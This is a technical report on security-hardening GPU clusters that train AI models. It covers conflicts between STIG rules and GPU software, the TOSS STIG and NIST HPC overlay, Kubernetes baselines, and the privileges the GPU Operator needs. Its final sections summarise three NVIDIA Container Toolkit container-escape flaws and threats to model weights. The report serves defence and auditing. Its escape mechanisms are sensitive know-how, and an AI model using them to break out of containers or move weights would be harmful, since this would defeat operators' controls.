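This rule affects GPU software during installation and during jobs. NVIDIA's installer normally unpacks itself into a temporary directory and runs from there. PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, can compile part of a model into a new shared library while a job is running. By default it saves that library under `/tmp`, and the job fails when it tries to load it. A container usually has its own `/tmp`, so the host's setting affects only jobs that run outside containers or share the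 host's directory.

Administrators can keep the rule and move the files. NVIDIA's installer has a `--tmpdir` option, which can point to a directory that only root can write to, and the administrator can delete that directory afterward. Penguin Solutions similarly tells administrators of STIG-hardened head nodes to set `TMPDIR` to `/tmp` before installing its cluster software, though that value wouldn't help on a machine that also blocks execution in `/tmp`. For research jobs, the operator can give each user a private cache directory that allows execution and set PyTorch's cache variable to it. An intruder with that user's account could also run programs from the cache, but other users couldn't put programs there.

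### Signed kernel modules

A kernel module is code that Linux loads into the running kernel, where it has full control of the machine. Administrators can configure a node to accept only modules signed with a trusted key. Secure Boot, a firmware feature that checks signatures as the machine starts, normally enforces this restriction on RHEL. An intruder with root access then can't simply load a module that hides files or copies memory.

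The GPU driver consists of several such modules. Many administrators install it with DKMS, which recompiles the modules whenever the kernel changes. Each newly compiled module needs a signature, or the GPUs won't work when the node restarts after a kernel update.

Turning off signature checks would fix that, but it would also let root load any module. It is better to use modules the operating-system vendor has already compiled and signed. If the vendor has none for the right driver version, the operator can create a signing key, register its public half in the firmware of each GPU node and sign the driver modules.

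The private signing key should stay on a separate build machine. DKMS can sign modules automatically on the node, but it needs the key there, and an intruder with root could then use it to sign a malicious module. A scan would still show that signature checking was on. Even if the key is stored safely, a signature proves only who approved the module, and a correctly signed GPU driver can still bring flaws into the kernel.

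Some operators go further and block all new kernel modules from loading once the machine has started. On a GPU node, they have to wait until the GPU, fabric and storage drivers are loaded. The block lasts until the next restart, so upgrading a driver requires a restart. The block can also stop a GPU Operator from loading drivers that it installs while the node is running.

### FIPS mode

The Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) include rules for cryptography in US government systems. In FIPS mode, an operating system limits its own cryptographic software to approved algorithms and validated code. The STIGs require FIPS mode so that military data doesn't depend on weak or untested encryption.

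FIPS mode can stop an AI job when a supporting software package calls MD5, an old algorithm that FIPS doesn't approve. Some packages use MD5 to give cached files short unique names, and the call can fail in FIPS mode even though no secret depends on it. The model's own arithmetic isn't cryptography, so FIPS mode doesn't affect it. Python lets programmers mark an MD5 call as not being for security. Correcting the call or replacing the package is a much smaller exception than turning off FIPS mode for the whole node.

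Some packages and containers include their own copy of a cryptographic library. A job that uses one runs without errors but may encrypt data with unvalidated code. A scan of the host doesn't detect this because the host's own setting is correct. An operator who has to meet the standard needs to check the libraries in each container that handles protected data or network connections.

### Hardening before or after installation

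Poolside tells customers to install its software first and apply the STIG last. The installation then starts from a clean system, and if a GPU container stops working after the STIG is applied, the customer knows that hardening caused it. Poolside also asks customers to keep the OpenSCAP reports from before and after hardening, and to check that all the GPU Operator's components are running. Penguin Solutions uses the reverse order for its head nodes. It applies the STIG with the operating system, then installs the cluster software.

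Hardening a machine after installing the GPU driver makes the first installation easier, but it can postpone problems until the first driver update, which takes place on the hardened machine. The forum report *NVIDIA drivers not working on RHEL 8.8 after applying DISA STIG* describes problems of this kind on a machine that had a working driver before it was hardened. Afterward, NVIDIA's checking tool returned "Operation not permitted" for an ordinary user, and for root it couldn't find one of the driver's libraries. During an attempt to reinstall the driver, one of its kernel modules failed to build.

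Nobody in the thread confirmed a cause. Allow-listing is plausible because `fapolicyd` produces the same "Operation not permitted" message when it blocks a program, but the user had applied hundreds of settings at once, so other causes are possible. The thread is one person's account of one machine, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Some settings leave no choice about the order. RHEL 10 requires administrators to choose FIPS mode when they install the operating system. Separate partitions for temporary directories are also much easier to create at that point. For the rest, an operator who builds one image for many nodes can combine the two approaches:

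1. Install the operating system with FIPS mode, Secure Boot and the final disk layout.
2. Install the GPU driver and container software from signed packages, on a build machine that outsiders can't reach.
3. Apply the remaining rules in small groups, restarting and running a GPU container after each group.
4. Reinstall or upgrade the driver on the hardened machine, to make sure that the next real update will work.
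5. Scan the result, document the exceptions and copy the image to the nodes.

Testing the settings in groups takes longer than applying them all with one large script, but when a container fails, the administrator has perhaps 20 settings to investigate instead of 400.

### Exceptions for GPU nodes

| Rule | Conflict with GPU software | Narrowest exception | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harden the eBPF compiler for all users | NVIDIA's older method can't read and edit the device program | None with the newer method, if tests pass; otherwise a value of 1 on GPU nodes only | Programs that privileged processes load are not hardened |
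| Block eBPF for ordinary users | Poolside turns the block off, but the need for this is doubtful | None unless a test shows a need | None if the block stays on |
| Keep SELinux on | Policy may lack a permission for GPU devices or a new runtime | Updated policy, or a local rule for the one blocked action | Containers gain that one action |
| Run only allow-listed programs | Blocks installers, new research programs and some containers | Signed packages and a fixed list on serving nodes; no list on research nodes | Intruders can run their own tools on research nodes |
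| No execution in temporary directories | Stops installers and libraries compiled during a job | A root-only directory for installation and private caches for users | Users can run programs from their own cache |
| Load only signed kernel modules | A locally compiled driver has no trusted signature | Vendor-signed modules, or the operator's own key kept off the node | Flaws in signed drivers, or theft of the key |
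| FIPS mode | Some packages call unapproved algorithms | Correct or replace the package | Containers may include unvalidated cryptography |

Most other operating-system rules apply to GPU nodes unchanged. Poolside's page lists only the two eBPF parameters as STIG exceptions for GPU compatibility, though it covers servers that run finished models, not research clusters. The ban on root login over SSH does not affect the GPU driver, nor do the rules on password strength, account lockout, ownership of system files and removal of old network services. Operators can also keep the `nosuid` option on network file systems and temporary directories, because GPU jobs do not need to run programs from there with another user's rights.

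## Tailoring baselines for shared supercomputers

An exception covers one rule on one system, so every site with the same conflict has to write and defend its own exception. Supercomputing centres, whose machines resemble AI training clusters, have dealt with this for years. Several centres eventually worked with DISA and NIST to rewrite the rules.

Tailoring changes the rule, so a node that meets the new version passes the scan. With an exception, the scanner keeps reporting a finding, and someone has to maintain the written justification for the exception.

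### A STIG written by a laboratory

Three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, run their clusters on the Tri-Lab Operating System Stack (TOSS). It is a version of RHEL with a modified kernel and additions for fast networks and very large file systems. *Development of the TOSS 4 STIG* (Lee, 2023) describes how Livermore got a STIG for TOSS. Lee, who was Livermore's security architect for high-performance computing (HPC), ranks a STIG above a CIS Benchmark, a vendor's guideline and the general controls of SP 800-53. Without its own STIG, TOSS would probably have had to meet the one for RHEL 8, with an exception for every rule that didn't fit.

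Livermore filled the vendor's role in DISA's process. It first contacted DISA in December 2020, demonstrated TOSS in January 2021 and got approval to write the STIG in February. From March, a DISA expert reviewed the draft rules every two weeks in an Excel spreadsheet, which was also the only way to ask questions. The first submission caused problems because it had hidden rows that nobody had filled in. Later that year DISA asked Livermore to resubmit, and they worked on the details over several rounds. Validation began on 15 December 2021, and Livermore gave the expert remote access for this work from January to May 2022.

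In June 2022, DISA published the STIG on a part of its portal that only holders of an approved digital certificate can open. Livermore could not access it. DISA's authorizing official hesitated to release the STIG publicly, then agreed to do so if Livermore's authorizing official asked. That official concurred on 12 December, and DISA released the STIG publicly on 29 December 2022. The restricted release came about 18 months after first contact, and the public release took another six months.

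### What the TOSS STIG changed

The RHEL 8 STIG limits concurrent sessions to 10 to prevent denial of service. According to Lee, the TOSS STIG allows 256. The higher limit still mostly serves that purpose, because it stops a runaway script from opening unlimited sessions.

The TOSS STIG also does not require an explicit allow-list of software, because people develop software on TOSS. Omitting the rule removes the protection it was meant to provide and makes the gap harder to notice. Every scan against the RHEL STIG would report a missing allow-list as a finding, but a TOSS node without one can get a perfect score on its own STIG.

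In a smaller change, DISA's *Tri-Lab Operating System Stack (TOSS) 4 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026) forbids direct root logins over SSH only when they come "from outside of the system", while the RHEL 9 STIG forbids all of them. A site can therefore allow root logins from the head node to compute nodes without causing a finding on each compute node. Administrators still have to log in to the cluster under their own names, but the site needs good logs on the head node to connect a later root session to a person.

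Livermore also adjusted some military wording so that other agencies could use the STIG. For example, the login banner can now be any US government agency's equivalent of the Defense Department's notice.

The current edition, version 2 release 5 of 19 February 2026, has 226 rules, of which 15 are CAT I, 202 CAT II and 9 CAT III. Most would suit any Linux server. Three of the CAT I rules disable Ctrl-Alt-Delete and three others forbid blank passwords. One CAT II rule covers wireless access, which supercomputers rarely have. Staying close to the RHEL original saves work, but as a result the STIG contains little about the parts that make a supercomputer unusual.

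DISA issued the first STIG for TOSS 5 on 7 April 2026. Its requirements come from the SRG for general-purpose operating systems, whereas Lee describes the TOSS 4 STIG as largely based on the one for RHEL 8. The new STIG includes the eBPF rule that can stop GPU containers. NIST lists it as suitable for centrally managed systems and for specialised systems that give up some function for security. NIST's entry does not list the differences from the TOSS 4 STIG, so a site that upgrades should compare the two STIGs rule by rule, starting with the session limit and the allow-list.

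An AI company without its own STIG can tailor a published profile with a SCAP tailoring file, which drops rules or changes their values without altering DISA's file. If the company records a reason beside each change, an auditor can see in one place what it changed and why.

### Different rules for different zones

A STIG covers an operating system, and a cluster may run the same one on its login, head and GPU nodes. But the cluster's four zones face different threats. According to HPCwire's (2023) report on NIST's early draft, the main worry in the storage zone is an intruder with high privileges who deletes, corrupts or falsifies data. Threats in the computing zone include firmware attacks and side-channel attacks, in which a program learns another program's secrets from indirect traces such as timing.

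Normal use can also look like an attack. Guo and colleagues, who defined the four zones in 2024, note that a parallel file system may stop responding when a user lists a directory with millions of files. A rule that treats heavy load as an attack would disrupt ordinary research.

The guide is intended to explain the architecture rather than serve as a checklist. Before it, centres had found it hard to share solutions. Guo (2024) gives two of the reasons in a presentation: institutions often work in silos, and they can't discuss some sensitive information in public.

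NIST then based an overlay on the four zones, Special Publication 800-234. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) published a draft for comment, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*. Lee, who had worked on the TOSS STIG, co-wrote it with people from other national laboratories, NASA, the Defense Department and several universities. NIST released the final version on 4 May 2026, according to its notice, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026).

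Like the draft, the final version by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) starts from NIST's moderate baseline, a standard selection of controls from SP 800-53, and tailors 60 controls. The draft takes 287 controls from that baseline, adds one, and leaves 228 of the 288 unchanged. More than half of the tailored controls gain only a discussion of how to apply them, with no supplemental guidance. The details that follow are from the draft, so operators should check them against the final wording before relying on them.

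The draft treats the zones differently on three basic points:

| Zone | Who can log in | Users' own software | Logging in again during a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | All authorised users and administrators | Allowed if the system's mission permits | Needs care, because sessions can be long |
| Management | Administrators only | Not allowed | Normal rules apply |
| Computing | Administrators, and users on nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them | Allowed if the system's mission permits | Can interrupt a running job |
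| Storage | Administrators only; users reach their files through other zones | Not allowed | Required for administrators |

A single rule on how often users must log in again would be too strict for a GPU node in the middle of a week-long job or too loose for a head node. Guo and colleagues report that HPC sites often let users go indefinitely without logging in again. They suggest compensating with other measures, such as a screen lock on the user's own computer. The management zone runs no research jobs, so this reason for relaxing the rule doesn't apply there.

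### Changes that keep a rule's purpose

**Concurrent sessions (AC-10).** The original control limits how many sessions an account can have open at once, and the organisation chooses the number. NIST's standard selections require it only in the high baseline, but the overlay adds it. Because HPC users run many interactive jobs, the overlay allows a higher limit than an office would set, and different limits in different zones. It recommends a risk assessment before choosing the number. The TOSS limit of 256 makes the same change but applies one figure to every machine.

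The original controls for multi-factor authentication, IA-2(1) and IA-2(2), require a second proof of identity, such as a hardware token, for both administrators and ordinary users. The overlay keeps this requirement for logging in to the cluster. After that, users can move between nodes under the same identity without another prompt. Prompting at every node would be impractical for a job that runs on hundreds of them. Switching to a different identity, such as an administrator's, requires the second factor again.

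The change still protects the cluster from an outsider with a stolen password. It does less against an intruder who has taken over a login node and can use the sessions already open there. A site can reduce that risk by requiring the second factor again at zone borders, which the draft allows.

**Shared accelerators (SC-4).** The original control requires a system to prevent information from leaking between users through shared resources. The overlay applies this to GPUs by requiring the system to clear one user's data from an accelerator before another user gets access. Otherwise the next job might read what the last one left in memory, which on an AI cluster could include model weights. This tailoring makes the requirement more specific without relaxing it. Clearing the memory protects weights only after a job ends, because they have to stay in the accelerator while the model runs.

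The overlay also saves some work without weakening security much. If a site's nodes are identical, Guo and colleagues consider it enough to scan one node for vulnerabilities, or one copy of the image if the nodes have no disks. This depends on the nodes being identical, so the site needs another way to detect any node that has drifted from the shared configuration.

### Changes that accept more risk

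**Allow-listing (CM-7(5)).** The original control requires an organisation to list the programs it authorises and block all others. In the access and computing zones, the overlay lets users run their own software if that is part of the system's mission, because staff would otherwise have to update the list continuously. The overlay partly makes up for this by having users run their programs without special privileges, keeping projects separate, and keeping user activity out of the management and storage zones.

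The overlay relaxes the control only in the two zones where researchers work, so head nodes and storage servers still need an allow-list. Under the TOSS STIG, by contrast, a site that runs TOSS on every machine could pass its scan without any allow-list. Adding one to the head nodes would still be sensible, because their programs change far less often than researchers' programs.

**Encryption on internal networks (SC-8 and SC-8(1)).** The original controls require protection for data in transit, normally through encryption. The overlay keeps that requirement for outside connections but accepts that encryption inside the cluster may slow it too much to be practical. It suggests using private networks that outside traffic can't reach instead. These don't protect the data from someone who already controls a switch or has tapped a cable. On an AI cluster, that data can include the model weights,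 which some training methods send across the fabric repeatedly. The overlay says internal encryption may become feasible as hardware and software develop, so a site should revisit this decision when it buys new equipment.

**Malware scanning (SI-3).** The original control requires regular scans of the system and scans of outside files as they arrive. The overlay favours watching programs as they run, because scanning a huge shared file system slows it down and thousands of nodes may scan the same files. The overlay also relies on anti-malware software on the computers people connect from. That may work at a company that issues every laptop, but it is weaker at a centre with outside collaborators, whom the draft elsewhere describes as part of a "large and diverse user base".

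**Logging (AU-2).** The original control requires an organisation to decide which events to log. A parallel job can record the same event on every node, and the volume can slow the cluster or fill the log storage. The overlay therefore lets sites remove duplicates and log fewer kinds of event if they can tolerate the risk. Logging has the highest priority in the management zone, followed by the access zone, and the lowest in the storage and computing zones.

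That order suits an operator whose main fear is an intruder taking over the whole cluster. It suits an AI company less well, because the weights sit in storage and in the GPU nodes, the two zones with the least logging. A user who copies weight files with a valid account may leave few traces in the management zone. The company can keep the overlay's priorities for ordinary events and add a log entry each time someone opens a weight file. These entries would be few compared with everything else that happens on thousands of nodes.

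### Whether a moderate baseline is enough

NIST's moderate baseline is for systems where a breach would cause serious harm, and its high baseline is for systems where the harm would be severe or catastrophic. Guo and colleagues chose the moderate baseline to make the overlay suit a wide range of HPC systems. They expect some operators to add more controls, and mention that a cluster with several separate customers may need its own overlay.

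Both versions of the overlay cite protecting AI models as a reason to secure HPC systems. However, the draft mentions AI models only in the abstract and introduction, and none of its tailored controls covers weights. The difference in priorities is clearest in the discussion of backups. The overlay describes full backups as impractical, partly because intermediate results "often change and have little innate value". That is true of many simulations, but a training checkpoint is also an intermediate result, and one saved late in training may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

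The overlay's advice on outgoing traffic has a similar weakness. Security equipment can slow a large transfer, so the draft suggests that a site can inspect a copy of the traffic and let the original continue. If the data is a simulation of the climate, a warning a minute later is usually soon enough. A 140-gigabyte model, though, takes about 11 seconds to cross a link of 100 gigabits per second at full speed:

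140 × 8 ÷ 100 = 11.2 seconds

An alarm after that would help an investigation but wouldn't recover the weights.

NIST has since begun to study AI clusters separately. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July 2026 draft, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) start from the HPC overlay and look for gaps. They count data exfiltration and model theft among the major threats. The access zone of an AI data centre is more exposed than a supercomputer's, they note, because it may also take requests for a model from outside users and exchange data with outside systems. For some high-security sites, they suggest limiting the rate at which data can enter or leave.

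The draft is an analysis and does not yet set requirements. It leaves out buildings, power, cooling and staff. The public could comment on it until 25 September 2026. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* says the draft's recommendations may later enter government contracts, as earlier NIST publications did.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends the high-impact control set as a starting point until there is a standard for AI data centres. Operators would then document where GPU fabrics and management networks need different measures. For a cluster with valuable model weights, this is a better starting point than the moderate set, but the operator still has to tailor the same difficult controls. For example, the moderate baseline already requires encryption in transit, and the HPC overlay relaxes that requirement inside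 the cluster. An operator who started from the high baseline and copied that change would also leave the fabric unencrypted.

Baselines with similar numbers of controls can also serve different purposes. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls for protecting weights against organised criminals and insiders, slightly fewer than the HPC overlay's 288. Both sets are adapted from SP 800-53, but RAND chose its controls to address 31 ways of attacking, whereas the HPC overlay adapts a general baseline to what works on a supercomputer. An AI company can use the HPC overlay for the cluster as a whole. Wherever weights are stored or loaded, it should reconsider each control the overlay relaxes and accept the change only if it is still justified given the risk of theft.

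## Containers and Kubernetes

Kubernetes assigns containers to machines, so anyone who controls it controls every GPU node it manages. A cluster that uses Kubernetes therefore needs a baseline for it as well as for Linux. Most Kubernetes rules work on an AI cluster without changes, but the rules that limit what a container may do conflict with the software that sets up the GPUs.

Kubernetes runs containers in small groups called pods. Every request to create, change or delete a pod goes to the API server, and a database called etcd stores the state of the cluster. The API server, etcd and a few helper services form the control plane, which runs on the head nodes. On each worker node, an agent called the kubelet starts the pods that the scheduler assigns to it. Administrators divide pods into namespaces, which are named groups with their own permissions and limits.

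### What the baselines check

DISA's *Kubernetes Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026) has 92 rules. Many of the checks search the control plane's startup files for a single option. The table gives an example from each main area.

| Area | Rule | Grade | Risk if a cluster fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API server | Refuse anonymous requests | CAT I | Access to the API amounts to root on the whole cluster |
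| etcd | Require certificates for connections | CAT II | Anyone who can write to etcd can control the cluster |
| Kubelet | Refuse anonymous requests | CAT I | Access to the kubelet amounts to root on its node |
| Permissions | Grant access by role | CAT II | Any user who can log in may be able to do anything |
| Namespaces | Keep users' pods out of the default namespaces | CAT I | Administrators can't set separate permissions or network policies |
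| Secrets | Keep passwords and keys out of environment variables | CAT I | Anyone who can look up a pod's definition may see them |
| Pods | Refuse pods that run as root or with special privileges | CAT I | An intruder in the pod can attack the host |

STIG Viewer's *Kubernetes Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026) contains 18 CAT I rules, 74 CAT II rules, and no CAT III rules.

The CIS Kubernetes Benchmark covers much of the same material. JupiterOne's *Level Up Kubernetes Security with Our New Rule Pack*, a vendor's account of version 1.11.1, lists 13 recommendations on permissions and 13 on pods. Examples include flagging roles with wildcard permissions and blocking privileged containers, which run without most of the runtime's usual limits. CIS (2026) announced in June that the benchmark's current version, 2.0.1, supports Kubernetes 1.34 and 1.35.

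The two baselines sometimes set different values. CIS calls for permissions of 700 or stricter on the directory where etcd keeps its data, so that only the owner can open it. The STIG allows 644 on the files inside, which lets every account on the machine read them if the directory is open. Since etcd can hold the cluster's passwords and keys, the CIS value is the better choice. The STIG's fix also applies 644 to everything below the directory, including subdirectories, which ordinary users can't enter without execute permission. If etcd runs under its own account, as the STIG's ownership rule suggests, it could lose access to its own files.

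Other STIG rules refer to old versions of Kubernetes. One requires version 1.12.9 (from 2019) or newer of the Kubernetes command-line tool. The CAT I rule on pods requires administrators to check for a Pod Security Policy, a feature that Kubernetes removed in version 1.25, and the check applies only to older versions. DISA directs administrators to the replacement, Pod Security Admission, which applies one of three levels to each namespace. "Privileged" allows everything, "baseline" blocks privileged containers and most access to the host, and "restricted" also requires pods to run as an ordinary user.

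Two CAT II rules forbid SSH on worker nodes. DISA wants operators to reimage a faulty worker node instead of logging in to repair it. That works well for nodes that serve a finished model. Staff who diagnose failing GPUs by hand, or researchers who expect to log in to the node running their job, will need an exception.

By default, any pod can connect to any other pod. *Hardening Kubernetes Workload* (Seriche, 2024), a draft guide for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory based on the CIS Benchmark, starts with a network policy that blocks all traffic into and out of a namespace's pods. Administrators then add a rule for each connection a program needs. Blocking outgoing traffic is particularly useful on an AI cluster because a compromised pod then has a harder time sending weights out. But the policy covers only the ordinary pod network, so a job with direct access to the fabric can bypass it.

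Both baselines also require an audit log of requests to the API server, kept for at least 30 days. The STIG requires the log to include the full content of every request and response. The log therefore shows who created a pod and which storage the pod mounted, but it does not record the opening of a weight file inside a running pod, because that is not an API request.

### What a managed service takes over

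In a managed Kubernetes service, the cloud provider runs the control plane. The customer can't log in to the control-plane machines or read their startup files, and so can't perform most of the STIG's checks on the API server and etcd. The control-plane and etcd tests in kube-bench, a free scanner, normally can't inspect a managed control plane either, according to GoLinuxCloud's *Audit Kubernetes Against the CIS Benchmark with kube-bench*.

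Google Cloud reports that its own product fails six of the CIS Benchmark's control-plane checks. Four concern file ownership, and two concern services that accept connections from other machines. The STIG has equivalent rules for all six, so the product would probably have findings under both baselines. A customer who couldn't run these checks would have to rely on the provider's published results, audit reports or government authorization.

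Customers still control permissions, pod rules, network policies and secrets, and usually the worker nodes. CIS publishes separate Benchmarks for Amazon's managed service (EKS), Microsoft's (AKS) and EKS Auto Mode, in which Amazon also manages the worker nodes. Some versions of Kubernetes that customers run themselves also have their own baselines. CIS (2026) covers Red Hat's OpenShift, and DISA has a STIG for RKE2, a version of Kubernetes for government users. Tenable's *DISA Rancher Government Solutions RKE2 STIG v2r5* has an estimated 22 items, compared with 92 in the general guide.

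### Why the GPU Operator needs root

The GPU Operator installs and manages GPU software from inside pods. It loads code into the host's kernel to install a driver. When it installs NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, it changes the container runtime's configuration on the host and may restart the runtime. An ordinary pod cannot do these things, so several of the Operator's pods run as root with access to the host's files.

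DISA warns that a pod running as root has root privileges on the host. This is accurate for a pod that also mounts the host's whole file system, but it overstates the usual case, because the kernel still confines a root process in an unprivileged container.

Applying the rule anyway can break GPU software. The US Defense Department keeps a shared code repository called Repo1 and a collection of hardened container images called Iron Bank. Repo1's *bug: nvidia gpu operator components require root permissions* describes an attempt to run the Iron Bank images of GPU Operator 24.3.0 on an RKE2 cluster. The people who built the images had changed the containers' user from root to an ordinary account named "nvidia", and none of the Operator's components started.

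One of them was the validator. To run its checks, it mounts the host's entire file system and then tries to switch its root directory to that mount, which an ordinary user isn't allowed to do. The person who reported the bug considered giving the "nvidia" account access to the necessary files, but expected the change of root directory to fail anyway.

Nine containers produced errors, many of them misleading. The errors stopped once the user patched the startup containers to run as root again. The report asks Iron Bank to switch all the GPU Operator images back to running as root.

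The configuration in the report disabled the Operator's installation of the driver and toolkit, but the remaining components still needed root. Putting the driver in the node's image, as administrators often do on hardened systems, therefore reduces the number of privileged pods but still requires an exception. Iron Bank also had no hardened versions of the driver, toolkit or GPU-partitioning containers, which make some of the deepest changes to the host.

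### Confining the exception

An operator could relax the pod rules for the whole cluster, but every user could then start a privileged pod. It is safer to limit the exception to the GPU Operator and the nodes it manages:

1. Install the Operator in its own namespace and run nothing else there.
2. Set Pod Security Admission to "privileged" for that namespace only. Use "restricted" for users' jobs, or "baseline" for jobs that can't meet it.
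3. Allow only the Operator's service accounts and a few administrators to create pods in the namespace or change its security level. Anyone else with that permission could get root on a GPU node.
4. Use node labels to keep the Operator's privileged pods on GPU nodes.
5. Put a taint on the GPU nodes, a mark that keeps away pods without a matching "toleration". The configuration in the Repo1 report gives the Operator's pods a toleration for the taint `nvidia.com/gpu`.
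6. Add an admission policy that accepts only approved images in the Operator's namespace.

A taint helps with scheduling but provides little security by itself, because users can normally add the toleration to their own pods. The same configuration sets a preference for running the Operator's controller, the program that manages its other pods, on control-plane nodes. If a cluster has other suitable machines, moving the controller there would keep extra software away from the API server and etcd.

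These steps limit who can use the exception, but they don't reduce the privileges of the pods that use it. An intruder who takes over one of these pods controls its node and can read any weights in the node's memory. The exception therefore needs the same attention as an administrator's account, including a record of who approved it.

Users' jobs rarely need such privileges. Seriche recommends that pods run as an ordinary user, with no special kernel permissions, no way to gain more privileges, and read-only access to their own file system. Many GPU jobs can run this way. Programs that compile code as they run need a writable directory, and jobs that use remote direct memory access often need permission to lock memory, but these exceptions grant much less access than a privileged container would.

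Security tools can also need exceptions to the Benchmark's pod rules. Seriche's configuration for kube-bench, the scanner that tests for compliance with the Benchmark, shares the host's process list and mounts several host directories, both of which the rules restrict. Kube-bench should also have its own namespace.

### Hardened images

The Iron Bank failure involved images that people outside NVIDIA had modified, so images hardened by the vendors themselves are an obvious alternative, and several are now available.

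Red Hat has released a STIG-hardened version of its Universal Base Image, the set of Linux files that other companies build their containers on. NVIDIA uses it for a GPU driver image on OpenShift. Red Hat says customers can deploy the GPU Operator confident that "a significant portion" of the security controls inside the image are already met. Customers still have to check the remaining controls, which Red Hat's statement does not specify.

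NVIDIA updated its STIG/FIPS driver container as recently as 17 July 2026 and requires a paid subscription for it. NVIDIA says it has tested the container on systems with and without FIPS mode. The hardening claim applies to the x86 image. Some NVIDIA GPU servers use Arm processors, so their operators should ask for separate evidence.

Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, supplies containers with STIG settings and FIPS-validated cryptography. It rebuilds them every six hours to include new patches, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix A*. The containers are meant to run on a host that also has the STIG applied. NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Partner Software* claims "full-stack compliance" for the containers and host together, so the claim depends on the customer's host.

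NVIDIA uses "distroless" images for the GPU Operator itself. These images leave out package managers and most other programs in a Linux system, often including the shell, the program that accepts typed commands. This gives an intruder fewer tools and administrators fewer packages to patch. Administrators also lose troubleshooting tools, so they may have to attach a temporary debugging container.

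In all these products, the compliance claim covers the contents of an image. An image has no kernel, so rules on kernel settings, disk partitions and signed modules apply to the host. The image also doesn't determine which privileges Kubernetes grants the container, and even a fully hardened driver container needs root to load its driver. Hardened images are worth using because they save work and remove unnecessary software, but the operator still needs the exception for privileged pods and has to scan the host.

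NIST's *Kubernetes STIG Ver 2, Rel 6 Checklist Details* similarly excludes additional services, such as a firewall or web console, from the Kubernetes STIG's scope. Those services need their own baselines. By the same reasoning, a cluster's perfect score on the Kubernetes STIG is little evidence of how well the NVIDIA software on its nodes is hardened.

### Three flaws in the Container Toolkit

In 2024 and 2025, researchers found three serious flaws in the Container Toolkit. Each has a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw. All three let someone who can run a container image of their own design break out of the container.

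| Flaw | Class | Effect | Affected versions | Fixed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Race between checking a file and using it | Container gains access to the host's files | Toolkit up to 1.16.1; GPU Operator up to 24.6.1 | Toolkit 1.16.2; GPU Operator 24.6.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Same kind of race, around the first fix | Container gains access to the host's files | Toolkit up to 1.17.3; GPU Operator up to 24.9.1 | Toolkit 1.17.4; GPU Operator 24.9.2 |
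| CVE-2025-23266 | Privileged helper trusts settings from the image | Attacker's code runs as root on the host | Toolkit up to 1.17.7; GPU Operator up to 25.3.0 | Toolkit 1.17.8; GPU Operator 25.3.1 |

**CVE-2024-0132**, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, became public on 26 September 2024. The toolkit checks a file's location before mounting it in a container, but a specially made image can redirect that location after the check and before the mount. According to GCVE's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10. NIST rated it 8.3 in its own database, partly because it judged the attack harder to carry out.

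A cluster could have met the Kubernetes STIG and still run a vulnerable toolkit. The check for the STIG's rule on keeping software up to date only compares the versions of Kubernetes components. Another rule checks for several versions of the same image in use, so it would not detect a single outdated one.

The pod rules would have reduced the damage, because a program running as an ordinary user can't open host files that only root may read. They can't stop the flaw from being exploited, since the toolkit sets up the container before the user's program starts. The program could still read host files that are open to everyone, and possibly files belonging to a host user with the same user ID. Those might include model weights on a node where a job's account can read them. SELinux should also block access to many host files if it is enabled and applies to the container.

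Linux STIGs require current security patches from the operating system's vendor, but vendors can be slow to release them. AWS's *ALASNVIDIA-2025-008* (2025) announced a fixed NVIDIA toolkit package for Amazon Linux 2023 on 6 March 2025, more than five months after the vulnerability was disclosed. SUSE, another Linux vendor, released its fix on 16 February 2026, almost 17 months after disclosure, and the affected products included its edition for supercomputers. Customers could get a fixed toolkit from NVIDIA sooner, but only if they tracked its software separately.

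**CVE-2025-23359** let attackers bypass the first fix. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23359*, a summary the security company labels as AI-generated, says researchers at Wiz and Trend Micro found it independently. A malicious image could mount the host's whole file system. The access was read-only at first, but an attacker could use it to reach the container runtime's control socket and start a privileged container. The attack reportedly also worked in gVisor, a Google tool that further isolates containers from the host.

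The pod rules would again have helped after the break-in, because normally only root and a small group of trusted accounts can access the control socket. The patching rule would have had the same gap as before. The AWS update of March 2025 installed version 1.16.2 of the toolkit's library, which is affected by this second flaw, disclosed the month before. Going by version numbers alone, an administrator who installed the update promptly would have fixed the first flaw but not the second.

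**CVE-2025-23266**, disclosed in July 2025, involved a helper program that the toolkit runs as root on the host while preparing a container. The helper accepted environment variables from the image, which an attacker could use to make it load their own code. The pod's user account made no difference because the helper ran outside the pod's limits. The pod rules would have helped less against this flaw than against the other two.

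A rule on which images may run would have helped with all three. Seriche recommends signed images, regular scans and controlled access to the image store. These measures are practical for a node that serves one approved model. Researchers who build new images every day will probably be able to sign them too, in which case the rule stops outsiders but not a malicious colleague or someone using a stolen account. For those clusters, the best protection is an inventory of toolkit versions on every node and a deadline for installing NVIDIA's updates.

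### The Container Device Interface

GCVE and AWS both state that CVE-2024-0132 does not affect systems that use the Container Device Interface (CDI). This is the newer of NVIDIA's two methods of connecting GPUs to containers, and it works as follows:

1. NVIDIA's software writes a file on the host that lists the device files, driver libraries and setup steps a container needs for each GPU.
2. The user's job requests a GPU by name.
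3. The runtime finds that name in the file and adds the listed items to the container's configuration.
4. The runtime mounts them along with the container's other files.

In the older method, NVIDIA's library, `libnvidia-container`, does this work after the runtime has assembled the container's file system. The library searches that file system, which comes from the image, and mounts files based on what it finds, so a malicious image can interfere with the search.

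Neither advisory explains why CDI is exempt, but AWS lists `libnvidia-container` as the affected package. With CDI, the runtime takes the list of files from the host and doesn't need the library to search the image, so an attacker has no such search to exploit.

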